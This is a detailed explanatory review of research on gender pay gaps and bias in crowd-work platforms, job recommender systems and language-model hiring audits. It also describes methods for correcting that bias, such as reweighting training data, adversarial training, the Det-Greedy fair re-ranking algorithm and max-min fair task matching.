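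A survey of 711 of the workers points to childcare as the reason. Mothers completed 80 fewer tasks per sitting than fathers and took 1.33 minutes longer between tasks. Among workers without children, working patterns and hourly pay did not differ significantly by gender. Women were also more likely than men to say they needed tasks they could easily combine with caring for someone.

The plug-in's users may not be typical of Mechanical Turk workers, because they chose to install it and it appealed mainly to less experienced workers. The measure of hourly pay also counts time away from the screen as working time if a worker had a task open. However, these problems would affect one-off tasks too, and Adams-Prassl found almost no gender gap for those. The gap was concentrated in batches of tasks, where an interruption breaks a worker's rhythm.

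### Why the two studies differ

The two studies seem to disagree about whether women choose worse-paid tasks and whether children matter, partly because they looked at different work. Litman and colleagues studied research tasks, while 98% of the tasks in Adams-Prassl's main analysis came from batches. The larger overall pay gap that Adams-Prassl found makes sense if uninterrupted work raises pay more in batches than in research tasks.

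They also measured different things. Litman and colleagues' results for single and childless workers are about the pay that tasks advertised. The second study's results for mothers are about actual hourly earnings, which also depend on how fast someone works. Childless women may therefore tend to choose tasks that advertise lower pay, while mothers may lose more time to interruptions.

The disagreement about task choice may be smaller than it looks. In the plug-in data, women's tasks paid 10.3 cents on average and men's paid 10.9, a difference of about 6%. This is close to the 5.8% difference in advertised hourly pay that Litman and colleagues found, although pay per task and pay per hour aren't the same. The plug-in data covers far fewer workers, and the standard error of the difference is 1.1 cents, nearly twice the difference, so a real gap of 6% could easily fail to reach statistical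 significance.

For one-off tasks, which are mostly research, Adams-Prassl estimates a gender pay gap of 2.6% after adjusting for the task and the worker's experience. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 7% to a small advantage for women. Litman and colleagues' gap of 32 cents, about 6% of average pay, lies within that range. Their unadjusted gap of 10.5% falls outside it, but isn't directly comparable because it includes the effects of task choice and experience.

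### What a pay gap says about recommendations

Both studies show that women can earn less even when clients can't discriminate against them directly, but neither shows that Mechanical Turk recommends worse tasks to women. A pay gap on a platform is therefore poor evidence of biased recommendations unless researchers also know which tasks each worker saw.

But the platform may still contribute to a gap that prejudiced clients didn't cause. Paying by the task and posting work in long batches both favour people who can work without interruption. These are design standards, like Taskrabbit's three free hours in a row. They apply equally to everyone, but they disadvantage mothers more than fathers because mothers are interrupted more.

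A recommender could widen the gap. Suppose a platform offers its best tasks only to workers who average less than two minutes per task. In the plug-in data, the average man (1.95 minutes) would qualify, but the average woman (2.25 minutes) would not. Women would then lose pay both because interruptions slow them down and because the platform offers them worse tasks. A system that maximizes pay per minute, like the one in Borchert and colleagues' simulation, could have a similar effect if it learned from each worker's past speed.

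The platform could avoid some of this by counting only the time a worker spends actively on a task. It would still reward faster workers, but it wouldn't treat a mother who stops to feed a baby as bad at labelling images.

Women on freelance marketplaces may also earn less because they ask for less. *Platformization of Inequality* cites research in which female freelancers asked for 74% of men's hourly rate. One woman interviewed for the paper, who worked in a technical occupation, said she had asked for much less than men did for years and was shocked when she compared rates directly. To measure how much a recommender contributes to unequal pay, researchers would need to separate its effect from the effect of these lower rates. This is difficult if freelancers lower their rates because they get few invitations.

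### What freelancers notice

*Platformization of Inequality* reports on interviews with 108 Upwork freelancers in the United States, conducted between December 2019 and March 2022. Of the 78 who discussed the role of identity, 56% thought gender affected freelancers' experiences or outcomes. Of the 35 who discussed race or ethnicity, 24 thought it mattered, and non-White participants were nearly twice as likely as White participants to think so.

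These freelancers were much more likely than the Toloka workers to think gender played a role. Differences between the countries, the questions or the platforms could explain this. Upwork requires a photograph of the freelancer's face, and clients compare profiles and talk to the people they hire. Toloka's workers rarely deal with clients in this way, so both groups could be describing their own platform accurately.

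Some freelancers suspected that clients overlooked them for particular kinds of work. One woman had renovated homes and taken courses in construction as an insurance adjuster, but clients never offered her a job writing about home construction, even when she applied. She assumed her gender was the reason. A White man who spoke only English had received several replies saying that the client wanted "English only candidates". He didn't know why, but mentioned his name as a possible cause.

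Others had benefited from their identity. A Black lawyer said that several Black clients liked working with him, and another freelancer had a client who wanted to support African American entrepreneurs. Speaking Spanish had helped one man win at least two clients. A model trained on these hires might learn to match workers and clients by ethnicity, which would help a minority freelancer only if enough clients wanted the match.

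Freelancers know even less about Upwork's software than about its clients. One Black technology worker worried that clients who doubted Black people's technical skills might also be lowering his Job Success Score, which affects a freelancer's place in search results. He said he had no confirmation either way.

Another Black freelancer, who works in data analysis, described clients who disappeared after the first contact and came back after one or two other people had failed at the job. If Upwork trained a model on these clients' first decisions, the model would learn that they preferred someone else, even though they later changed their minds.

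## Do workers who differ only in gender see different jobs?

On China's four largest job boards, workers who differ only in gender see some different jobs, although most of the jobs they see are the same. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested these boards with pairs of made-up job seekers who were identical except for gender. The boards advertise ordinary salaried jobs rather than crowd work, but the experiment is the cleanest evidence on which jobs software shows to workers. On Taskrabbit, Hannák and colleagues had to compare the rankings of real workers, who may have differed in ways nobody measured.

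Crowd work platforms differ from these boards in ways that could make the bias smaller or larger. The Chinese boards require job seekers to state whether they are male or female. Taskrabbit and Fiverr didn't list workers' gender in 2015, so their software would probably have had to rely on proxies for it. Freelancers also look for work more often than people with salaried jobs, which gives a platform more clicks, applications and ratings to learn from. Clients on freelance marketplaces often approach workers, whereas on one of the Chinese boards, 82% of the résumés that employers downloaded in 2018 came from people who had applied.

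### Pairs of job seekers on four job boards

Zhang and Kuhn chose 35 job types on each board, such as data analyst in the software industry. Men dominate some of these jobs, women dominate others, and some are mixed. For each job type in each of four large cities, they created profiles for a man and a woman with three years of experience and for another pair with 13 years. This made 560 profiles per board and 2,240 in total. The two people in a pair had equivalent education, jobs and pay, and wanted the same kind of work. Only their names and declared gender differed.

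Both members of a pair published their profiles at the same time, and the researchers immediately saved the jobs that the board recommended to each. Two weeks later, the pair logged in again, and the researchers saved each one's top ten recommendations, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and saved the new top ten. They did this three times at two-week intervals, so each job seeker applied to 30 jobs. By April 2021, the researchers had collected 177,320 recommendations.

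The man and the woman in a pair saw the same ads 87.6% of the time. The remaining 12.4% isn't evidence of bias in itself, because even two identical men might get slightly different lists if a board spreads applicants across vacancies. But the jobs that only one of the pair saw also differed in a consistent direction:

| Jobs shown to women, compared with men | Jobs that only one of the pair saw | All recommended jobs |
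|---|---|---|
| Posted pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Share from firms with over 1,000 workers | 2.7 percentage points lower | 0.3 points lower |
| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

The gaps in the last column are small mainly because the shared ads dilute them. For pay, 12.4% of 1.54% is 0.19%.

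To measure stereotypes, Zhang and Kuhn checked the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads against four outside sources: published word lists, a survey on Mechanical Turk, a survey on a Chinese platform, and ChatGPT. "Patient" got the maximum female score of 4 because all four sources associated it with jobs for women. An ad's score was the sum of its words' scores.

Jobs that only the women saw more often mentioned carefulness, administrative tasks, regular hours, maternity leave and the applicant's face or figure. Jobs that only the men saw more often mentioned leadership, work under pressure, overtime and night work. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical ad from the women-only group has more stereotypically female content than about 72% of the men-only ads. Across all recommended jobs, the figure is only 53%.

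### How the timing separates three causes

A job board's software could produce these gaps by matching the content of a profile to job ads or to the profiles of similar workers. It could also learn from recruiters' behavior, so if recruiters for administrative jobs open women's profiles more often, the software may start showing women more of those jobs. It could also learn from a job seeker's own applications and suggest similar jobs.

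Zhang and Kuhn could distinguish between these causes because they don't all become possible at the same time:

| When the researchers saved the list | Profile content | Recruiters' reactions | Own applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| On publishing the profile | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Two weeks later, before applying | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Seconds after first applying | Possible | Possible | Possible |

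When the profiles were first published, no recruiter had seen them and nobody had used them to apply for a job, so the software could base its recommendations only on the profiles themselves. Each pair was identical apart from gender and name. Chance is unlikely to produce differences in the same direction across 1,120 pairs, so the software must have used gender. Zhang and Kuhn consider it unlikely that the software inferred gender from names, since the job boards had exact data on gender and Chinese law didn't explicitly forbid them to use it.

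Most of the bias was already present in the first lists of jobs. Among jobs that only one of the pair saw, the gap in stereotypically female content was 95% as large in these lists as in the whole experiment, and the gap in stereotypically male content was 88% as large. The gaps in experience and firm size were slightly larger than in the whole experiment. The pay gap was 77% as large, but with so few jobs it was no longer statistically significant.

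Recruiters' reactions and the job seekers' own applications added little to the gaps in pay, experience or firm size, which showed no significant trend over the following weeks. The gap in stereotypically female content, however, grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10 across all recommended jobs. One reason is that the lists overlapped less over time, as the share of differing jobs rose from 9.7% to 17.6%. The 95% figure doesn't reflect this growth because it covers only jobs that just one of the pair saw.

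Recruiters probably caused some of the increase. The share of differing jobs rose most in the first two weeks, before anyone had applied, and pairs whose profiles recruiters opened more often went on to get less similar lists. These pairs may also have been looking in fields with more vacancies, which would give a board more jobs to choose from. The effect of applications is less clear. The lists differed more within seconds of an application, but the new jobs weren't significantly more stereotyped.

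The experiment may underestimate how much software learns from workers' behaviour. Both members of a pair applied to the top ten jobs the board showed them, which were mostly the same, so their histories stayed similar. Real workers choose which jobs to apply for. A woman who ignores administrative jobs could teach the software to stop suggesting them, while one who applies only to those jobs could end up seeing little else. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, whereas a feedback loop on a freelance marketplace could run for years.

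Matching on text doesn't always produce much of a gender gap. In *Gender Bias in Computer Science Job Advertisements*, Dutta (2025) ran five simple text-matching programs on LinkedIn ads with artificial CVs for men and women. The applicant's gender was only weakly related to how masculine or feminine the wording of the recommended ads was. One program recommended a disproportionate number of ads with feminine wording to both women and men.

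### Do gaps this small matter?

It's hard to argue that workers who differ only in gender see jobs with different pay. The average recommended job on the Chinese boards paid about 206,000 RMB a year, and the gender gap across all recommendations was less than 400 RMB. If a woman applied to 30 jobs on her list, and the list overlapped with an otherwise identical man's by the average amount, he would have seen about 26 of those jobs too. She can also use the search box to find jobs that the board didn't recommend.

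The steering towards stereotypical jobs is harder to dismiss. Women who never see the jobs that mention leadership can't apply for them, and will then seem uninterested. Jobs that ask for less experience are also probably more junior, which could affect a career for longer than a small difference in starting pay. The four boards have over 100 million active job seekers a month, so even slight steering affects many people. The experiment also held the job type constant, so it would miss a board that steered women away from software engineering altogether.

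A job board could defend showing women more jobs with regular hours on the grounds that more women than men want them, but this fails people whose preferences are less common for their gender. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men want regular hours, and the board can show each person only one kind of job. If it shows everyone jobs with regular hours, 100 of the 200 people see jobs that suit them. If it shows those jobs to women and the others to men, the number rises to 120, but 40 women who wanted the other jobs and 40 men who wanted regular hours are shown jobs they don't want. Zhang and Kuhn suggest asking workers what they want, which in this example could suit all 200. The profiles in their experiment included no preference about hours or travel, so the boards were inferring these preferences from gender.

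### A French recommender that never saw gender

The Chinese boards used gender directly, but a recommender can produce similar gaps without it. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) audited MUSE, a system that researchers developed with the French public employment service. MUSE learned from about 242,000 past hires in one region, and its input didn't include gender. The employment service wasn't using MUSE to advise job seekers at the time of the audit.

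Women's top recommendations paid 2.3% less than men's and involved 2.9 fewer hours a week. These were real people, unlike the Chinese pairs, and the men and women were often looking for different jobs. Bied and colleagues therefore compared men and women with similar qualifications and search criteria, including occupation, desired pay and desired hours. In this comparison, the pay gap fell to 0.4% and the gap in hours to about 23 minutes a week.

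The remaining gaps could come from other information in the data, such as work history, the text of a CV or the number of children. The data did contain proxies for gender, since a separate model could predict a job seeker's gender with about 88% accuracy from facts such as occupation, education and desired pay.

It's debatable which of the two pay gaps better measures unfairness. The 2.3% gap includes differences that job seekers chose, but the 0.4% gap may leave out too much. If a woman asks for lower pay because employers have underpaid her before, the adjustment treats her request as a preference.

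Bied and colleagues also compared MUSE's recommendations with the jobs people got. Among comparable people who had found work, women's recommended jobs paid 0.5% less than men's, while the jobs they took paid 1.0% less. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. But the gender gap in occupation was clearly smaller in MUSE's recommendations than in the jobs people took. Women were 14 percentage points less likely than similar men to get a job in a male-dominated occupation, and MUSE was 6 points less likely to recommend one to them.

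So a recommender that learns from unequal hiring doesn't necessarily make it more unequal. This counts against the strongest version of the claim by Williams and colleagues, although a system that only repeats an old pattern can still help preserve it. The women in this group took jobs 1.7 km closer to home than comparable men did, but MUSE recommended jobs to them that were half a kilometre farther away, so its recommendations didn't just reflect the women's preferences.

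Other measures of fairness produce different results for the same system. For 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men, MUSE's top 20 recommendations included the job the person eventually got, so it was slightly more accurate for women. But women's top recommendations matched their own search criteria slightly less well than men's did.

### Job advertisements on social networks

In earlier studies of live platforms, researchers bought job ads on social networks and used the networks' statistics to find out who saw them. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) describe a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which Facebook showed job ads to fewer women than men. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation was that retailers pay more to reach women, so an algorithm that keeps ad costs down shows job ads to men instead. Job boards don't have this problem, because job ads there don't compete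 with retail ads.

These studies also had little control over who was qualified for a job. Imana and colleagues (2021) addressed this by comparing ads for jobs that need similar skills, such as selling jewellery and selling cars. If far more women see the jewellery ad, a difference in skill is unlikely to be the reason. But this is a weaker test than running the same job search for two people who differ only in gender.

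### Which jobs does a language model give to women?

Audits usually test how language models choose applicants, which is closer to ranking workers for clients than to recommending jobs. One large audit used enough job ads to also show which kinds of jobs the models choose women for.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, took 332,044 ads from an Indian government job portal and tested six small open models, which anyone can download. For each ad, the model had to choose whether to invite "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified, to an interview. The researchers then compared the advertised pay of the jobs for which each model chose the woman and the man. Because some models rarely chose one of the two, the researchers also adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose the woman for half the ads. In the table, their pay gaps are converted from log points to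 percentages:

| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman, with "Mr." and "Ms." swapped | Pay in women's jobs | Pay in women's jobs, if women get half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 22% higher | 57% lower |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | No difference | 13% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 4% lower | 9% lower |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 15% lower | 9% lower |
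| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 15% higher | 16% higher |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 20% lower | 48% lower |

According to the paper's summary, most models tend to favour men. The callback rates don't support this, since three of the six models favoured women, or four with the order swapped. Ministral seems to have chosen mainly by position, so its 1.4% rate is almost no evidence of whether it favours men or women. It tended to choose the woman only when the ad explicitly asked for one, so the 22% pay advantage is equally uninformative.

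The last column is more useful because it compares the models at the same callback rate. Five of the six models gave women the worse-paid jobs. Gemma shows why callback rates aren't enough, as it chose women for most jobs but tended to choose men for the better-paid ones.

The researchers examined Llama 3.1 more closely because the order of the names hardly affected it. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. It also associated flexible schedules with women and night shifts and travel with men, much as the Chinese boards did. Its small pay gap disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation, so the gap came from the kinds of jobs it chose women for.

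Asking a model to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X probably exaggerates the influence of gender, since the model has no other information about them. Real applicants have different records, and a strong portfolio may outweigh a slight preference for one gender.

### ChatGPT as a hiring manager

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, took 120 real résumés and changed only the name or the pronouns. They asked each model, in separate queries, how qualified the person was, whether it would hire them and what it would pay. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2).

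Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to get the job, and nearly every model rated them as better qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less money. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. A client who used such a model to shortlist workers and suggest a fair price could therefore favour women for the job but pay them less than men.

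### Do newer models favour women?

Many language models treat men and women differently when they choose applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 US job ads. Each model assessed one applicant at a time and answered whether to offer a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gap.

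*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference with Japanese résumés. Five models rated women an average of 0.16 points higher than men on a 1-to-10 scale. Removing the names almost eliminated the difference, so the models were evidently reacting to the names.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained later models to avoid bias. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, give only limited support for this. They compared ten open models before and after the later training stage that teaches models to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This training raised women's chances by 1.1 percentage points, or by only 0.5 points excluding one unusual model.

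Age mattered more than gender in that study. The later training lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points, with drops in eight of the ten models. The models' choices also became much more alike. For 20% of older applicants, at least nine of the ten fully trained models chose a rival, compared with 15% of younger applicants. If several marketplaces use similar models, an older freelancer whom one marketplace overlooks may do no better on another.

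### The same models as career advisers

Models that favour women as applicants can still give them worse advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models what salary a job candidate should aim for. The candidates had the same qualifications but different first names and pronouns. All four models recommended lower salaries for women, with gaps from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

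Each of these models also took part in at least one of the hiring tests:

| Model | Interview, yes or no (Gao and colleagues) | Rating of a Japanese résumé (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | Salary advice (Born and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | Not tested | Lower for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No significant gap | Higher for women | Lower for women |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Higher for women | Lower for women |
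| Llama 3.3 70B | Favoured women | No significant gap | Lower for women |

A platform that tested GPT-5.4-mini only as a recruiter could conclude that the model treats men and women equally, then use it to suggest rates without knowing that it suggests lower ones to women. Companies have released newer models since these tests, and the results so far give little reason to assume that a new model will behave like its predecessor.

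Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The models more often advised women to ask for remote work, parental leave and flexible hours, and men to ask for company shares and help with relocation. The prompts didn't mention children or any wish for flexibility. This is similar to what the Chinese boards did, except that here the software influences what workers look for before they see any jobs.

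The effect could be more direct on a freelance marketplace, where workers often set their own prices. An employer may have a fixed range that limits the damage from a low salary request, but a freelancer who lists a low hourly rate will usually be paid that rate. However, the study covered salaried jobs and didn't test whether people follow the advice.

### What is missing for freelance marketplaces

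There are few comparable tests of the software that matches freelancers with jobs. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* didn't cover the marketplace's own recommender, and in Zheng's experiment people rather than software made the choices. In comparisons about leadership, the odds of preferring the woman to the man were 1.31 to 1 when both were American and 1.35 to 1 when both were Indian, but neither result was quite statistically significant.

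Researchers could create pairs of new freelancer profiles, as Zhang and Kuhn did with job seekers. But the profiles wouldn't have years of genuine reviews, so the experiment would mainly test how a marketplace treats newcomers. It would miss most of what the software learns from clients' reactions and from freelancers' own choices, the two causes that the Chinese experiment had the least time to measure.

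## Can a changed algorithm correct the bias?

A platform can change its algorithm to show clients more of the workers it used to rank low. In a hiring experiment, people then chose more of those workers. But a new ranking can't make clients want someone they would turn down anyway. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated hiring and from LinkedIn, not from real hires on a freelance marketplace.

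Developers can repair the data before a model learns from it, train the model in a way that hides workers' gender, re-rank the list the model produces, or give the software a different goal, such as distributing tasks so that the worst-off worker does as well as possible.

### Repairing the data

Deleting gender from the records leaves the prejudiced labels in place. Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training, so that gender and hiring no longer go together:

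weight = expected number of records ÷ actual number of records

Suppose clients hired 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an overall rate of 30%. If gender had made no difference, they would have hired 30 of each. Each hired woman therefore counts as 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 records and each hired man as 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Among those not hired, each woman counts as 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875 and each man as 70 ÷ 60 = 1.17. With these weights, both groups have a hiring rate of 30%.

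Reweighting works well if prejudice caused the whole gap. If some of the gap arose because the men had more relevant experience, the model will undervalue that experience. Weights also can't supply outcomes for workers whom clients never saw. Platforms could add synthetic records, which Kumar and colleagues list among the methods researchers have tried, but someone would still have to decide what the missing outcomes would have been.

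Another way to try to correct the bias is to change the text. Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, using about 900,000 résumés and 12 million job ads from a Dutch recruitment company. Their software turned each résumé and ad into a list of 300 numbers and recommended the ad whose numbers were closest to the résumé's. The company had already removed names and contact details, yet a classifier could still tell women's résumés from men's with an AUC of 0.94. For a sample of 10,000 résumés, the jobs recommended to women paid €0.81 less per hour than those recommended to men, or about €1,680 less a year.

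The researchers then replaced words such as "she" and "woman" with neutral ones and trained the text model again. The AUC changed only slightly, to 0.93, and the pay gap grew to €1,900. They replaced only 11 pairs of words and suggest that a longer list might work better, though they doubt anyone could make a complete one.

### Training a model to hide gender

Rus and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which sets parts of a model against each other. A generator rewrites the 300 numbers for each résumé. From the new numbers, a classifier predicts which of 21 industry groups the job seeker is interested in, while an adversary tries to predict the job seeker's gender. The generator learns to help the classifier and mislead the adversary. In simplified form, it tries to minimise:

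error in predicting interests − error in predicting gender

As the adversary gets better at detecting clues to gender, the generator has to remove more of them. The model needs data on people's gender during training, but not when it makes recommendations.

The average pay gap fell to €180 a year and was no longer statistically significant. The recommended jobs also paid both women and men more than before. But the median gap rose from €0.22 to €0.33 an hour, so the smaller average gap doesn't mean the typical woman's recommendations caught up. In education, research and science, women's recommended jobs had paid €1.39 an hour more than men's and now paid €1.41 less.

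Adversarial training hid gender only partly, since the AUC was still 0.82. It also made the model worse at predicting interests. The true positive rate, which is the share of people's stated interests that the model found, fell from 37% to 21%. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, but it is less informative here because job seekers chose about two of the 21 groups on average, so a model that predicted no interests for anyone would also be about 89% accurate.

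Rus and colleagues used word2vec, an old way of turning words into numbers, but researchers are now studying newer text models. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) compares how much nine of them reveal about gender, and examines whether adversarial training can replace removing gendered words or only add to it. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited six text models of the kind that match résumés with jobs. As the title suggests, both the way developers adapt such a model and the data they use can affect its bias.

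### Re-ranking the finished list

Re-ranking leaves the model alone and rearranges its results. LinkedIn's Det-Greedy algorithm, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe, starts with a target share for each group. It then fills the list from the top, following these steps at each rank:

1. Multiply each group's target share by the rank number and round down. This is the minimum number of people from the group who should be on the list by that rank.
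2. If a group would fall short of its minimum, add its highest-scoring remaining candidate. If several groups would fall short, choose the one whose next candidate has the highest score.
3. If no group would fall short, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. The maximum is the same product rounded up.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju used Det-Greedy in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* to re-rank three lists of ten workers from Taskrabbit. They set the targets at 58% men and 42% women, the proportions among all workers on the site. On the first list, Taskrabbit had placed the three women at ranks 4, 7 and 10. Det-Greedy rearranges it as follows:

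| Rank | Minimum men, women | Men, women already placed | Next man's score | Next woman's score | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.8686 | 0.8485 | Man |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.8590 | 0.8485 | Man |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.8502 | 0.8485 | **Woman** |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.8502 | 0.8395 | Man |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 0.8481 | 0.8395 | **Woman** |
| 6 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0.8481 | 0.8339 | Man |
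| 7 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 0.8467 | 0.8339 | Man |
| 8 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 | 0.8384 | 0.8339 | **Woman** |
| 9 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 0.8384 | None left | Man |
| 10 | 5, 4 | 6, 3 | 0.8372 | None left | Man |

At rank 3, for example, the women's minimum is 0.42 × 3 = 1.26, rounded down to 1. No woman is on the list yet, so the algorithm adds one even though the next man has a slightly higher score. At rank 10 it should add a fourth woman, but there isn't one.

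The women move up to ranks 3, 5 and 8. With the usual discount for lower ranks, their exposure changes like this:

Before: 0.431 + 0.333 + 0.289 = 1.053  
After: 0.500 + 0.387 + 0.315 = 1.202

Women's share of the list's total attention rises by 14%, from 23.2% to 26.5%. This is still less than their 30% share of the candidates, because men keep the first two places, which get 36% of the attention.

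Rounding down disadvantages smaller groups more. Det-Greedy guarantees a group with a 42% target a place in the top three, but a group with a 10% target has no guaranteed place before rank 10. A client who reads only the top five may see nobody from the smaller group, even though the list meets every target. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) summarises FA\*IR, an earlier method that uses a statistical test to set the minimum at each rank. Det-Greedy extends the idea to more than two groups.

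### Did people choose more women?

Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk to act as employers. Each participant picked four of ten workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: help with moving, event staffing and shopping. The workers came from three Taskrabbit lists, each paired at random with one of the jobs. Depending on the participant's group, the lists were in Taskrabbit's order, in random order or in a fair order based on Det-Greedy. For some participants, the researchers also swapped the workers' genders, so that each list had seven women and three men, but left the profiles otherwise unchanged.

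The fair lists in the experiment had women at ranks 2, 4 and 6, instead of the 3, 5 and 8 that the published algorithm produces. Rounding the minimum to the nearest whole number instead of down would produce the experiment's ranks. Those ranks give women 31% of the exposure on the first list, so the experiment tested a stronger correction than the published algorithm.

In the original version, where 30% of the candidates were women, participants chose women this often:

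| | Taskrabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | | | |
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| **All four choices** | | | |
| Moving | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order brought women's share of first choices close to their share of the candidates in all three jobs. Random order produced between half and two thirds of that gain, which suggests that women had lost many first choices because Taskrabbit ranked them lower. The gains were much smaller when all four choices counted, perhaps because participants who needed four people looked further down the list anyway. A client who hires only one freelancer has less reason to look that far.

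The effect also depended on the workers' records. On the first list, the men had completed an average of 306 tasks and the women 63, so a better position could only partly make up for the difference in experience. On the second list, a woman had completed more tasks than anyone else. Women already received over 40% of participants' four picks, and for event staffing the fair order slightly lowered their share. On the third list, everyone had completed two tasks or fewer. With little else to distinguish the workers, the fair order increased women's share of all four choices by 5 to 10 percentage points.

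A worker's position in the ranking could matter more on a real marketplace, where a client may never reach the second page, than it did here, where participants saw all ten workers on one page without scrolling. It could also matter less, because the researchers gave participants a reason to trust the order by telling them that the algorithm had analysed each candidate's full résumé, and because participants never saw prices or written reviews, either of which could outweigh a small difference in rank.

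### When employers already prefer one gender

Across all the rankings, participants chose this many candidates from the smaller group, out of four picks:

| Job | When the three were women | When the same three were men |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Event staffing | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| Shopping | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Participants thus tended to prefer men for moving and women for the other two jobs. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent gender preference, as they did for moving. A ranking influences whom employers consider, but has less effect on what they think of that person:

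chance of being hired = chance that the employer considers the worker × chance of being chosen once considered

Suppose re-ranking raises the chance that an employer considers a woman from 40% to 60%. If employers hire 30% of the women they consider, her chance of being hired rises from 12% to 18%. If prejudice lowers that rate to 10%, her chance rises only from 4% to 6%.

The experiment's results support this only weakly. Women's share of first choices actually rose most for moving, by 17 points. Much of that gain came from the second list, where the fair order moved the most experienced candidate, a woman, from sixth to second place, and women's share of first choices for moving rose from 25% to 61%. On the third list, where the candidates were most alike, the gain was 7 points for moving, 12 for event staffing and 9 for shopping, which fits the explanation. But over all four choices on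 that list, moving again had the largest gain. Each figure comes from only about 60 participants per ranking, so chance could explain some of the differences.

The preference clearly remained even with the fair order, since women got 28.5% of the four picks for moving and about 33% for shopping. Sühr and colleagues also cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues with unranked candidates, in which adding more women corrected some of the bias but not in every job. If clients think women can't lift boxes, a platform probably has to change what clients know about the workers as well as the order it lists them in.

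### Sharing tasks with the worst-off worker in mind

A microtask platform could also share out the work itself under max-min fairness, which means choosing the assignment that gives the worst-off worker as much as possible. *Fair-by-design matching* (2018) traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

Suppose two workers can each take one of two tasks, and pay depends on how much of the task they complete:

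| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $30 | $15 |
| Ben | $15 | $5 |

Giving Ana the first task and Ben the second produces the highest total, $35, but Ben earns only $5. The max-min rule swaps the tasks, so the total falls to $30 and each worker earns $15.

Finding such assignments is feasible even on large platforms. *Fair-by-design matching* gives an exact method that works with millions of workers and tasks, although it assumes the platform knows them all in advance. Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues (2022), in *Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching*, address the harder case in which tasks keep arriving, and name Mechanical Turk and Upwork as examples. Their algorithm first computes one plan for the platform's profit, one for the worst-off group of workers and one for the worst-off group of clients. When a task arrives, it picks one of these plans at random, using weights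 that the platform sets.

The three goals compete. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that if an algorithm guarantees each side some percentage of its best possible result, the three percentages can't add up to more than 100. They simulated the algorithm with New York taxi trips, because the data were available, and assigned drivers and passengers to groups at random. Switching from only the profit plan to only the workers' plan raised the worst-off group of drivers from 40% to 57% of its best possible result and reduced profit by 13%.

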